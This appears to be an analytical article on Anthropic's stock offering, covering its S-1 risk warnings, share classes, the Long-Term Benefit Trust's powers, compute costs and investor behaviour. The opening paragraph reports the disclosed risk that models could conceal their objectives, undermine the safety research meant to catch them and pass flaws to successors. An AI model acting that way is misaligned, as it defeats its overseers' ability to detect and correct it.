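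Anthropic listed the same plan among its risks. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. One generation of models could pass its flaws to the next, and Anthropic might not detect them. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result.

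Anthropic disclosed in an amended S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A few days later, in a study published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

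Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some researchers at competing companies doubted the study. They complained that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. The blog's author works at OpenAI, so he isn't neutral, but the complaint about the missing data is serious. METR can object publicly to a removal, which helps, but outside readers still can't repeat its calculations.

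The disclosure also shows why warnings from a company that is selling shares are hard to interpret. It would alarm an investor who fears losing control of AI but attract one who wants the fastest-growing developer. Anthropic had to disclose the fact in either case, so readers cannot infer its motive from the sentence.

Its political warnings are easier to interpret as business risks. Anthropic told investors that people might object to positions it took, or didn't take, on political, social and environmental questions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Public hostility to data centres could affect its access to electricity and water. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation and Amodei's personal reputation as risks. A serious accident at a competitor could lead to stricter rules for everyone, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want its rivals to be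 careful.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit company, is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The legal form allows directors to give up profit for safety, but the decision is theirs, so it matters who selects them.

The company has five classes of shares, of which only one was for sale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares the arrangement with those of other companies that founders or families control. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out what each class does:

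| Class | Main holders | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners | No general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' joint company | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

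Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Amodei therefore can't control the vote alone, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders' block even if every other shareholder joins them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if the founders can't reach a majority, their share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. For example, if three founders have left and the other four split evenly, public shareholders would in effect decide the outcome.

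The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as the company's main innovation, an addition to the ordinary public benefit form that was supposed to commit Anthropic to safety while investors still made a profit. The trustees can replace a majority of the directors, who could dismiss Amodei or decide whether to release a model, but the trustees can't do either themselves.

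The Trust could therefore win a dispute with Amodei under the formal rules, but shortly before the offering it had not chosen a majority of the sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October the Trust controlled four of the seven board seats, one of which was empty. The other three directors included Dario and Daniela Amodei. If the board had split three to three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote.

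Someone can also overrule the Trust, though accounts differ about who. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper that said a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. According to the LessWrong post, the company's certificate of incorporation doesn't grant this power, so it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

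If he is right, Anthropic has given its employees a formal share in the kind of power that OpenAI's staff used against their board in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees replaced the directors to remove Amodei, founders and employees who wanted to keep him would have a legal way to respond. This might prevent a destructive crisis, but it also makes the Trust weakest when the founders and employees agree and the trustees think they are wrong. Employees with valuable shares might well side with the founders against a long pause.

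The members of the Trust and the board's safety committee have more experience of running organisations than of studying AI risk. Anthropic intends the Trust to have five members with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the safety committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such directors may be very good at asking whether managers follow their own rules, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

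The Trust becomes more important when most of the founders have left and their special share has disappeared. The board will then divide into three groups with three-year terms, and one group will come up for election each year. Replacing a majority of directors through ordinary elections would take at least two years. This protects the board from impatient shareholders, whether the board is cautious or careless.

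### Pressure from bills and fortunes

Amodei promised not to give in to business pressure. The founders' votes make this promise more believable, because shareholders who want faster growth can't remove him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported in September that Anthropic had warned in an early version of the S-1 that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests.

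Besides shareholders' votes, Anthropic faces financial pressure. It earns money mostly when customers use its models, but many of its payments for computing power are fixed. It expected to pay SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about 55% of its third-quarter revenue, which was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a pause drove customers to a competitor, Anthropic's revenue would fall, but it would still owe SpaceX the same amount.

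Anthropic could last for some time in such a period. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash and similar holdings before the share sale, and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. He explains that most of the $80.7 billion loss Anthropic reported for the same half came from notes that rose in value along with its shares. During a six-month pause, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $18.6 billion, a large sum but not enough to force it to keep training. Its commitments over several years are much larger, and it made them assuming that its sales would keep growing.

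The founders have a personal interest too. The holdings that Financial Express lists for the seven of them on 30 September, including certain stock options, total about 1.7 billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price is worth about $1.7 billion to them together. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, which would leave them about $49 million each per $1 rise. The pledge greatly reduces their personal gain from a higher price but doesn't remove the incentive, because a founder who wants to fund good causes also wants the shares to be valuable.

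### Why investors bought the shares

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed 17% higher, at $97.17, on the first day of trading. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than the record $75 billion that SpaceX had raised earlier in the year.

Some analysts had expected Anthropic's governance to deter investors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that the company's status as a public benefit corporation could cause some investors to discount the shares. PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 that month and said the S-1 could move the score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, which left much more room for it to fall than to rise. Any discount was too small to prevent strong demand, though nobody knows what the company would have been worth with ordinary shareholder control.

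The demand also doesn't show that investors rejected the warnings. Suppose three investors each have $83 and are choosing between one Anthropic share and an index fund. All of them expect that, without a catastrophe, the share will be worth $250 in ten years and the same money in the fund $163. They also think a catastrophe would make both worthless. The table shows the expected value of each choice:

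| Investor | Chance of catastrophe | Anthropic share | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the warnings | 20% | $200 | $130 |
| Discounts them | 1% | $248 | $161 |
| Ignores them | 0% | $250 | $163 |

All three buy the Anthropic share. The believer's fear lowers the value of both investments to her by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect her choice between them, much as such fear hardly affected the venture partner considering a frontier developer. It might lead her to save less and spend more now, which is why Chow and his co-authors look for such fears in interest rates.

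A disaster short of extinction should affect the share price more than the prospect of extinction does. If an Anthropic model caused $500 billion of damage, lawsuits could bankrupt the company, and its shareholders would be alive to bear the loss. An index fund would lose much less, so an investor who expected such an accident had a reason to avoid Anthropic. The warning about insurance is therefore more relevant to the share price than the warning about extinction. The first-day price suggests that buyers thought such an accident unlikely, or thought the expected growth was worth the risk.

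The price also reflects the opinions of a limited group. At a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, Anthropic sold only about a twentieth of the company, so many worried investors could stay away without leaving shares unsold. Index funds buy a company's shares once it joins their index, whatever their managers think about AI. Many buyers surely never read the 93 pages of risk factors.

A survey of the buyers could separate these groups better than the share price can. Each buyer would estimate the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of an accident that ruins only Anthropic, then say whether they would have bought fewer shares if either estimate had been higher.

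### OpenAI's postponed offering

In June, Axios expected OpenAI to publish its S-1 by the time Anthropic set its price, which would have let investors compare the two. OpenAI instead postponed its offering.

A company can delay an offering because it wants a better price or isn't ready to publish its accounts, while still training models at full speed. OpenAI's 11-day training pause and its decision to withhold a model are therefore much better evidence of caution than the postponement of the offering. An S-1 published this autumn would also have had to cover the attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit.

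OpenAI's nonprofit structure is another possible complication. An expert quoted by Fortune in June suggested that if the structure made it difficult to sell shares at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to change the agreement they had reached in October 2025. The prospect of going public would then have weakened a safeguard before any shares were sold. The postponement doesn't confirm this prediction, and Anthropic's successful sale counts against it, because investors accepted a trust that can replace most of its board.

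### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders who want a listed company to be more careful can ask for a vote at its annual meeting. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines, and won 37.5% of the vote in February 2024. A similar proposal at Netflix won about 43% that June. Both results were high for proposals that management opposed, but the proposals concerned responsible AI, including its effects on workers, rather than catastrophic risk.

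Such shareholder votes usually don't bind the company, but a large minority can embarrass the directors and warn them of trouble. Meta resisted for years shareholders who raised children's safety as a policy issue, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times.

Outside shareholders would find it harder to pass a proposal at Anthropic. If 43% of Class A votes supported a proposal to publish more about AI risk and the founders voted their special share against it, the proposal would receive only about 21% of the total vote. Even unanimous Class A support would fall just short, at 49.9%. The founders could also defeat a shareholder proposal that Anthropic stop delaying its models.
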